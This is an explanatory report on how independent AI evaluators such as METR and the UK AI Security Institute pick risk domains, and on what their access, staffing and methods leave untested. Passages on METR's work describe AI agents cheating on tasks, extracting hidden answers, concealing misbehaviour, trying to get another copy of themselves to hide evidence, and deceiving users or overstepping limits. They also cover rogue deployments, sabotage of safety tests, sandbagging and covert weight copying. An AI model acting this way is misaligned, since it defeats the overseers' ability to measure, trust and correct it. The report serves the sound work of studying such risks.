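# How independent AI evaluators choose which risks to test, and which they leave untested

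## Who are the independent evaluators, and what does it mean to cover a risk?

Independent AI evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or check the developer's own account of the risks. They include charities, companies and government institutes. They work mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the best current performance. Each evaluator chooses only a few risk domains to test. A risk domain is a class of possible harm that an evaluator tests as a unit, such as biological misuse, cyber misuse or loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

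A developer that plans to release a model next month might give an outside group three weeks' access for a pre-deployment evaluation. The group might have specialists in computer security and loss of control, but no biologist.

Its work starts from threat models, which are described paths from what an AI system can do to a specific harm. For example, a criminal with little technical skill might get working attack code from the model and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The group then tries to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs the harmful task with the model than without it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends fitting the test to the person in the threat model, for instance by taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. Testers may also need a harmless stand-in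 for the real task, since directly testing the ability to cause mass harm would itself be dangerous. Finally, the group attacks the model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and other measures that stop it from giving harmful help.

On release day the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and risks and may summarize the group's findings. The group's own report should include a coverage disclaimer, a statement of what it did not assess or could not establish. In this case the disclaimer should mention at least biology. If no other independent evaluator has adequately examined the model's biological risks, there is a coverage gap.

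### How close the tester stands to the developer

Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, sorts testers by their distance from the developer (*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, 2025). The developer's safety team is the first party. The group with three weeks' access is a second party, because the developer let it in. Longpre also puts the AI Security Institute here, along with OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its faults. Third parties have no tie to the company, such as a journalist, doctor or academic who tries the model after release. They are the most independent, though in-house teams have the deepest access. Longpre wants all three kinds of testers, partly because AI products had by his estimate reached about a billion people, in more languages than any in-house team is likely to speak fluently.

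The term "third party" is not used consistently, though. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a third-party evaluator, and many writers use the term for any tester outside the company. Readers who see it in a system card therefore cannot tell from it whether the developer invited the tester, or on what terms.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An outsider with no contract escapes that influence but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. How independent an invited group is therefore depends on what the developer could withhold from it if the findings were unwelcome.

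### Evaluation, review and audit

In the running case, the group runs its own tests on the model, which is an evaluation in the ordinary sense. If the developer instead gave the group its internal risk report and the evidence behind it, and asked whether the conclusions hold, that would be a review. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, did both in 2026. It published a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and a separate external review of one section of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. That section covered risks from automated research and development.

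A review can take several forms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that speaks for developers, describes three kinds of assessor. Some re-run the developer's key tests. Others check whether a test measures what it claims to, such as whether a quiz on pathogens captures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. A third kind traces the reasoning from results to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe a design as its makers intended it, and that reading them is less effective than hands-on attacks at finding new ways around the safeguards. In an evaluation, by contrast, the group may learn a good deal about the model but nothing about whether the developer acted sensibly on the results.

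An audit is more demanding than either. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. A frontier AI audit would include security practices, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions. They propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. They say current practice reaches level one at most, and that levels three and four are not yet feasible.

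Three weeks of testing is not an audit by that standard, and evaluators have resisted the word. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

### The main bodies

Six organisations recur in this field.

| Body | Type | Main domains |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Loss of control over advanced AI agents |
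| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government research body | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; safeguards; autonomy and control; influence on people |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government centre in the Commerce Department | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; foreign AI systems |
| Apollo Research | British firm | Deception by AI systems |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological misuse |
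| Irregular | Security company | Cyber misuse |

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free tokens (the units of text by which companies meter model use) from those companies. Free tokens compromise its independence less than a fee would, but the companies whose models METR tests still bear part of the cost of testing. METR's supporters also include AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, so charity and government evaluators are less separate than they appear in the table.

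AISI is much larger. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The report also said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and it cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is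 a poor guide to its activity. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from its parent institute, NIST. The centre also has duties beyond testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which fits poorly with the role of a neutral examiner.

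The other three are more specialised. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes Apollo Research as one of the British organisations that grew up around AISI and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

### Five dimensions of coverage

Suppose the group in the running case reports that it "tested the model for cyber risk". That phrase only partly describes the evaluation's coverage. Coverage is the set of risk domains, models, stages of development and questions that an evaluation examines, and how deeply it examines them. An evaluation can be thorough in one of these respects and thin in another.

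Type of harm is the most obvious dimension. AISI found that even within cyber work, a model's performance can vary greatly between areas, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much the model would help in another.

Evaluations also differ in whether they measure capability, what a model can do, or propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. Developers often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testing these models shows how much dangerous help they can provide, but not whether they would do something harmful that nobody asked for while working alone on an innocent task. For most of its history, METR measured what agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether they might take actions that no human intended.

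Coverage also varies by model. In October 2026, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, AISI had written that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI's findings about the Google model could not replace a test of Anthropic's.

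The stage of development matters because AI systems keep changing. If the developer in the running case adds a web-search tool two months after release, the group will have tested a system that customers no longer use. AISI lists new tools, longer inputs and further specialised training as changes that could justify retesting. Risks can also go untested before release, since a company may use a model internally long before outsiders see it.

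Depth is the hardest of the five for outsiders to see. Before February 2025, AISI described three tiers of testing. Light testing is automated and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. It can cover many areas, but its accuracy is low and it gives evaluators little confidence that they have found the most the model can do. Standard testing adds manual work and some probing by experts, and takes one to two weeks. Elevated testing adds full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies with human participants, and can take several weeks. A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next.

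In its three weeks, the group could run the light tests and follow up an odd result at the standard tier, but that would take most of its time. The elevated tier, which AISI reserves for large jumps in capability or concerning findings, would hardly fit. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal end state, and left open how well results at a light tier predict what a deeper one would find. This matters because if a light test misses a problem, the deeper tests that might have found it are never run.

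### Why capacity is limited

Evaluators are limited most by staff. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members invite outside evaluators to test their models, acknowledges that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. An assessor needs expertise in both AI systems and the harm being tested, so a security specialist cannot fill in for a biologist. The most informative methods also need the most people. AISI noted that red-teaming by experts usually covers fewer areas than automated tests and tries each scenario only once, and that studies with human participants are not practical for every domain. AISI has at least 100 technical staff, which is a lot for this field, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri still warn it against overstretching them.

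Short access to a model makes this worse. AISI responded by designing and reviewing its experiments, and even drafting the form of the report, before the model arrived. It also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, though how similar the two needed to be was an open question. This preparation saves days, but an evaluator that must fix its questions in advance will tend to find the risks it already had in mind.

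Computing costs money too. According to the Forum, re-running a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computation, and agents that work through long tasks use many tokens. The free tokens METR receives cover some of this, but not salaries or equipment. METR told donors in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that each of its primary workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026, which is about half of CAISI's annual budget.

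Secrecy limits how freely an evaluator can use its staff. It also means an outside group can't simply call in a specialist, such as a biologist, partway through an evaluation. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. AISI divides its staff into named groups on a need-to-know basis. Some work also needs secure premises. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings, and detailed threat models often draw on sensitive information about hostile groups.

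All of the above depends on the developer agreeing to the test. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. AISI asks for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. The developer can grant some of these requests and refuse others. A group that receives only the public version may conclude that the model can't do something when its safeguards are only blocking it.

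An evaluator can be denied access to a model even when the developer is willing to provide it. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is most of the three weeks in the running case. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

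## How does METR choose what to assess?

METR concentrates on loss of control, though it also takes other dangers seriously. In a March 2025 comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR asked for formal standards for measuring capabilities that threaten the public directly, such as carrying out cyberattacks and developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It asked for the same standards for capabilities that amplify the risks from AI systems themselves: working alone for long periods, automating AI research and subverting human control. Nearly all of METR's own tests concern this second group of capabilities.

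Loss of control is still too broad to test directly. METR explained how it narrowed the question in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. A year later, METR had changed much of that approach, in good part because of weak points in the 2025 argument.

### From AI takeover to two precursors

METR started from AI takeover, a scenario in which advanced AI defeats human civilisation, strips governments of power and perhaps kills large numbers of people. It acknowledged that researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, but thought the risk serious enough to examine. Nobody can test a model for takeover directly, and the abilities required seemed far off. METR therefore looked for precursors, capabilities that would make takeover much more plausible, and settled on two.

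AI R&D automation means that AI systems make AI researchers more than 10 times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. METR worries that this could cause or worsen many other risks if someone stole the technology or handled it carelessly.

Rogue replication is the ability of an AI system to get and keep the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut it down. A model with this ability might, for example, make money by fraud and use it to rent servers to run copies of itself.

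METR reasoned that if a model lacks both capabilities, the overall risk of takeover is probably low. This rule is useful to a small organisation because it replaces a question that nobody can answer with two narrower ones that software tasks can partly answer. It also explains much of what METR leaves out. METR did not test for persuasion or misuse by criminals because neither is part of the chain from precursor to takeover.

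The argument also affected which models METR had to consider. Both precursors could cause harm before a model's release, because a developer can use a model to speed up its research without the public knowing. METR therefore wanted to know what OpenAI might build over the next six months as well as what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do. It used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly as the latest data point on a trend.

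### How METR used the time horizon

METR tracks that trend with a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can work. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

METR had AI agents attempt 170 tasks, ranging from short software problems to AI research problems that take a person about a day. It already had estimates of how long each task takes a person, mostly from contractors who had done the tasks. It fitted a logistic curve, which shows a model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and used it to find the task length at which that chance was 50%.

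METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes about half the time, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR had evaluated in August 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the figure fell to about 30 minutes.

METR then projected the trend forward. It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a plausible current horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models. It started the projection 60 days before the release, because OpenAI might already have had equally capable models in-house. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which only one sample in 40 exceeded. This worst case reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR thought most other reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours,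 and it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

Finally, METR thought that a model with a 20-hour horizon could not do either of the things it feared. Such a model would fail at least half the time on projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks.

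For AI R&D, METR also reasoned that an AI cannot make a researcher ten times faster if reading, checking and correcting its code takes more than a tenth of the time the researcher would have needed to write it. This holds even if the AI produces the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI that does nearly all the engineering with very little oversight, and a model that often fails at day-long tasks cannot do that. Rogue replication looked even harder, because the model would have to run complex operations while police and fraud investigators were trying to find it.

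METR also had evidence that its tests overstated what the models could do. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August summarises a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

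This argument is careful, but it depends on a judgement that METR could not check well. METR never stated how long a horizon would be enough for either precursor, so the claim that 20 hours falls short is a judgement about what such models would still get wrong. The test suite had very few tasks of that length. METR calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best real agent on every task would score about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after removing seven tasks it thought faulty.

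The projection also assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR based part of this on assurances from OpenAI, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's capabilities. METR did not verify them.

### A way around both precursors

Even if every measurement was right, the argument fails if AI systems can bring about a takeover without either precursor. METR itself named sabotage inside an AI developer, or inside another institution that relies heavily on AI agents, as one such path.

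An AI agent that writes much of a developer's code could quietly weaken the test meant to catch dangerous behaviour in the next model. It could do this without making anyone ten times faster or leaving the company's servers. If nobody noticed, people would be less able to prevent a takeover later.

METR found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max unreliable and argued that it was therefore unlikely to have sabotaged METR's own evaluation in any sophisticated way. The same unreliability would hinder a long, secret campaign against a developer. But a single well-placed flaw might take only minutes to write, and an agent that works on a company's code every day has many chances to write one. A time horizon below 20 hours is much weaker evidence against this kind of sabotage than against the model's ability to automate a research laboratory.

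METR left sabotage out of the report. It had covered sabotage in its GPT-5 evaluation three months earlier, but as the work continued, it found it harder to decide what counted as sabotage. Deleting the results of a safety test clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an agent commits sabotage when it puts less effort into safety research than into other work, or writes a confident summary that hides an unfinished job. METR still looked for signs that the model had tampered with the evidence of the evaluation itself.

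The other reason was limited access. METR thought that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. To judge sabotage, an evaluator has to know what the agents are allowed to access inside the company and who checks their work. METR had the model for about two weeks. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. Two days later it sent OpenAI a draft of the report. METR had only OpenAI's own account of the company's internal arrangements. OpenAI stated that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

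METR still worked on sabotage, but it now did so by reviewing arguments that a developer had written. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. This approach solves the access problem only when the developer has written such an argument and is willing to share it.

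Leaving sabotage out was reasonable, since a superficial assessment could have been worse than none. METR concluded that the overall risk of takeover from on-trend OpenAI agents over the next six months was very low. Because the evaluation left out sabotage, its evidence supported only a narrower conclusion, that takeover through these two precursors was very unlikely in that period.

### Why METR tested capability before alignment

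The next OpenAI model that METR reported on was GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. METR again assessed what the model could do but not its alignment, meaning how far its aims and behaviour match what people intend. METR's reason was that, with current models, limited capability did more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. A model that is unable to cause a catastrophe does not have to be trustworthy, but this reasoning will no longer hold once models are capable enough. METR said it expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improved.

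In practice the model's behaviour spoiled the measurement of its capability. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

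| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate by only about an hour. Sol's estimate under the standard method was below even the worst case METR had projected for April, which supports the projection. The other two methods put the estimate far above the 20-hour bound. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

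METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. This evidence is weaker than what METR had in November. The conclusion also covers only full automation. A month earlier, METR had criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

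METR had this measurement problem with more than one model. It introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, but within weeks the set was close to the limit of what it could measure, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. METR was still reporting the problem in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

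METR reported what it noticed about Sol's alignment, though it had not set out to test it. Besides the cheating, it described incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model concealed misbehaviour and sometimes tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found these incidents somewhat reassuring because they were fairly blatant and OpenAI had caught them, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. A future model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

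Bad behaviour shows that the developer's monitoring works, but apparent good behaviour may show only that the monitoring has stopped working. METR said that nobody can tell whether a model is behaving well or the monitoring has failed in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Access would not remove the difficulty of testing propensity, which METR's progress report for December to February describes. Evaluators can easily sample a model's behaviour with existing tools, but models usually detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do. METR was considering very realistic simulations, though it was unsure whether they were feasible. It was also exploring probes of a model's internal activity that might reveal whether it has detected a possible test, and ways for companies to track and investigate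 incidents in real use.

METR therefore had a practical reason to measure capability first, in addition to the reason it gave about risk. It had methods for measuring capability, though these were becoming less effective, whereas it lacked good tests for alignment and, in most evaluations, the access it would need to run them.

### From single models to whole companies

Testing each model at its public release makes little sense if the danger comes from models that a company is already using internally. In its progress report for September to November 2025, METR said it would periodically assess the loss-of-control risk of each company as a whole and combine the results into an assessment of the entire industry. It also intended to start work on alignment in 2026.

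METR ran the pilot in February and March 2026 and published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used these models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the pilot assessed what the agents inside these companies could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether such an attempt could succeed given the companies' monitoring and safeguards.

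To assess capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It combined the results with what the companies reported about their use of agents. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

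Alignment, which the single-model evaluations had left out, took up about as many pages as capabilities. METR relied mostly on real incidents and put little weight on staged demonstrations or propensity benchmarks, which is sensible if models behave better when they are being tested. The incidents came from system cards, private reports by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how far it had gone to hide this.

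METR found that when tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. However, companies can report only the incidents they notice, so this evidence could miss others.

METR framed its overall conclusion around what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

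This is a better question than the one METR asked in November 2025, because an agent could start a rogue deployment on its developer's own computers even if it couldn't survive in the outside world or speed up anybody's research tenfold. The 2025 argument could have missed that danger, which the pilot addressed directly. METR told its donors that broad analysis and deep access had allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Progress reports to donors tend to be somewhat promotional, but METR had good reason to make this claim.

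METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May, with a long part on alignment. In June it evaluated Sol through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model, and tested only capability. METR's view of which risks matter is very unlikely to have changed in a month, so the difference in scope is probably due in good part to what each arrangement let it see.

### What METR assesses now

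By November 2026, METR had grouped its recommendations to developers under three topics in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*: alignment, control and AI R&D acceleration. Alignment includes whether a developer's training might suppress evidence of worse misalignment, the worry METR had raised about Sol. Control concerns whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm. Of the two precursors of 2025, AI R&D remains, though METR now writes of acceleration instead of automation, and rogue replication no longer has its own heading.

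METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 shows how narrow a single-model test can now be. It covered only AI R&D, and METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks. One task, a constrained version of the public NanoGPT Speedrun competition, requires the model to do AI research. METR did not assess the model's alignment. It tried to judge whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The second question is about the company, so five tasks and API access to the model can do little to answer it.

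METR was examining that question separately, with far more access. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal performance data on released and unreleased models, records of staffing and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

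METR's main estimate was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

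In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. That exceeds METR's 2025 threshold, a tenfold speed-up that it had defined as a precursor to takeover, but it would be unwise to take the estimate literally, since developers in METR's own trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows that the old definition was ambiguous. A researcher can write code many times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast, perhaps because experiments still need time and computing power. METR's newer focus on how fast a developer's models improve is closer to what matters for the risk.

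METR had deeper access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. His point about rivals is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the risk that METR is studying, but readers must still take METR's word for a good deal of its assessment.

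This kind of access also lets METR examine a developer's own account more closely. In its May 2026 review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own evaluations.

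Before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026, METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public report would have struggled to reach that view.

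In October METR had also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The report covers chemical and biological weapons too, and METR has published no review of that part. METR has widened its scope a great deal since 2025, but almost entirely within loss of control.

A new model is now less likely to get a full report from METR, whose site lists nine reports on model evaluations for 2025 and two for 2026 up to November. METR still measures other models for its public record of time horizons, but it now puts more effort into assessing companies and their internal systems. It can learn more about loss of control that way, but only at developers that give it access.

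Money constrains METR less than it did when METR was asking donors for about $5 million per workstream. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* page. Donors may pay these over several years, so the total is not comparable with an annual budget. METR plans to spend the money on studying autonomous capabilities, tracking recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), evaluating monitoring systems, conducting risk assessments and investigating AI incidents, among other things. It did not name any new domain, such as biological misuse.

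## How do government institutes choose their risk domains?

METR chose its own focus, loss of control, and its donors fund that work. Government institutes have less freedom, because ministers and senior officials can add or remove domains. Britain's AISI has published criteria for choosing its domains and works on six. The American centre, CAISI, has a short mandate that covers trade and diplomacy as well as testing for security risks.

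### AISI's criteria and its six domains

*Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, gives three criteria for prioritising risks. The risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI would make it notably worse, and a government-backed research body would be the best organisation to work on solutions. AISI describes these as only some of the factors it weighs, and doesn't rank them or say whether a domain must meet all three. The criteria can therefore guide a decision, but they aren't enough to determine whether a particular risk belongs on the list.

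Cyber misuse meets all three easily. AISI worries about attacks on critical national infrastructure and about criminals running profitable attacks on a larger scale. Better models raise both risks because they can do work that used to require an expert. Government involvement matters because security agencies hold much of the knowledge about hostile hackers. AISI works out attack scenarios with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then identifies the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests for these abilities.

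Dual-use science covers scientific skills that can be used for good or harm, such as knowledge of chemistry that could help somebody make a weapon. This domain also fits the criteria well, but the agenda gives almost no detail about it. AISI states in a footnote that it will not cover the details, and elsewhere that its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods and objectives. Much of that work is for officials in Britain, the United States and allied security services, who can read material that the public can't. AISI may therefore have run biological tests of models without publishing them.

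In the autonomous systems domain, the possible harm is extreme and depends on advanced AI, but the case for a government body is weaker because METR, a charity, already does similar work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks loss of control down into smaller abilities and tests them in environments with simulated websites and networks. One benchmark has 50 tasks related to self-replication. In one of them, a model must do a legitimate job while secretly copying out a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

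METR put off its work on alignment until 2026, but the AI Security Institute's (AISI) 2025 agenda already included tests of whether models tend to preserve themselves or undermine human control. AISI also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms or hides what it would do. For instance, a model might behave well until it sees evidence that the date is too late for pre-deployment testing. By June 2026, AISI was listing alignment, control and autonomy as separate research areas.

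Criminal misuse fits the criteria less neatly. Fraud hurts many people, though seldom on the scale of a biological attack, and the Home Office and police can tell the AI Security Institute (AISI) which crimes matter most. It is harder to show that the most advanced models in particular add to the risk. AISI acknowledged that nobody knew which kinds of crime AI was most likely to increase. In its early tests, it asked models for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without alerting the auditors, and had another model grade the answers. These tests used single written questions and measured only whether the model complied. They can't show uplift, since a much older model or an ordinary web search might supply the same answer.

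Societal resilience is an even broader domain that includes people relying too heavily on AI, AI agents destabilising markets, changes in employment, and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Many of these problems come from how widely people use AI, so even a mediocre model could cause them if millions of workplaces used it. A pre-deployment evaluation would therefore miss most of the risk. AISI planned to collect data on how businesses and individuals use AI, and to conduct interviews, case studies and field observations.

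AISI studies human influence mainly through laboratory experiments with volunteers. It looks at open persuasion, emotional attachment to chatbots, and influence that people don't notice. In one study, humans and chatbots play a game in which a detective talks with another player, who may lie, and must work out that player's gender. AISI considers this kind of deception a critical step toward loss of control, so the human influence work also supports its work on autonomous systems.

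Bias might also have qualified by these standards. Biased software for hiring or welfare payments can harm many people, and a government body could be well placed to test for it. The main objection is that older and simpler systems can be just as biased, but that also applies to some of the harms under criminal misuse and societal resilience. The published criteria don't clearly exclude bias, but a minister had already excluded it three months before the agenda appeared.

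### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

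Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the new name as better reflecting the priorities the team had always had. But he did change some things, creating the criminal misuse team and instructing the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

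The institute's original remit was also wider than Kyle suggested. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that it would explore every risk from social harms "like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But a spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities for the institute.

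The institute's published work supports the spokesperson's account more than Sunak's. By May 2024 the institute was testing models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and how well their safeguards worked. No post on the AI Security Institute's *Blog* from before the renaming has bias as its stated subject. Kyle seems to have ended a commitment that the institute had done little to carry out. Ending it still matters, because the institute was growing quickly and could have begun work on bias later.

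Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to this loss. He told The Independent that a narrower approach could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through its own institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms if its institute would not handle them.

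Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, had a different complaint. He called the change a downgrade of ethics in AI development and argued that security and transparency support each other. He feared that if the government stopped paying attention to the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make the decisions about that data for it. His concern is mostly about who oversees developers' choices, and a bias test before release would only partly address it.

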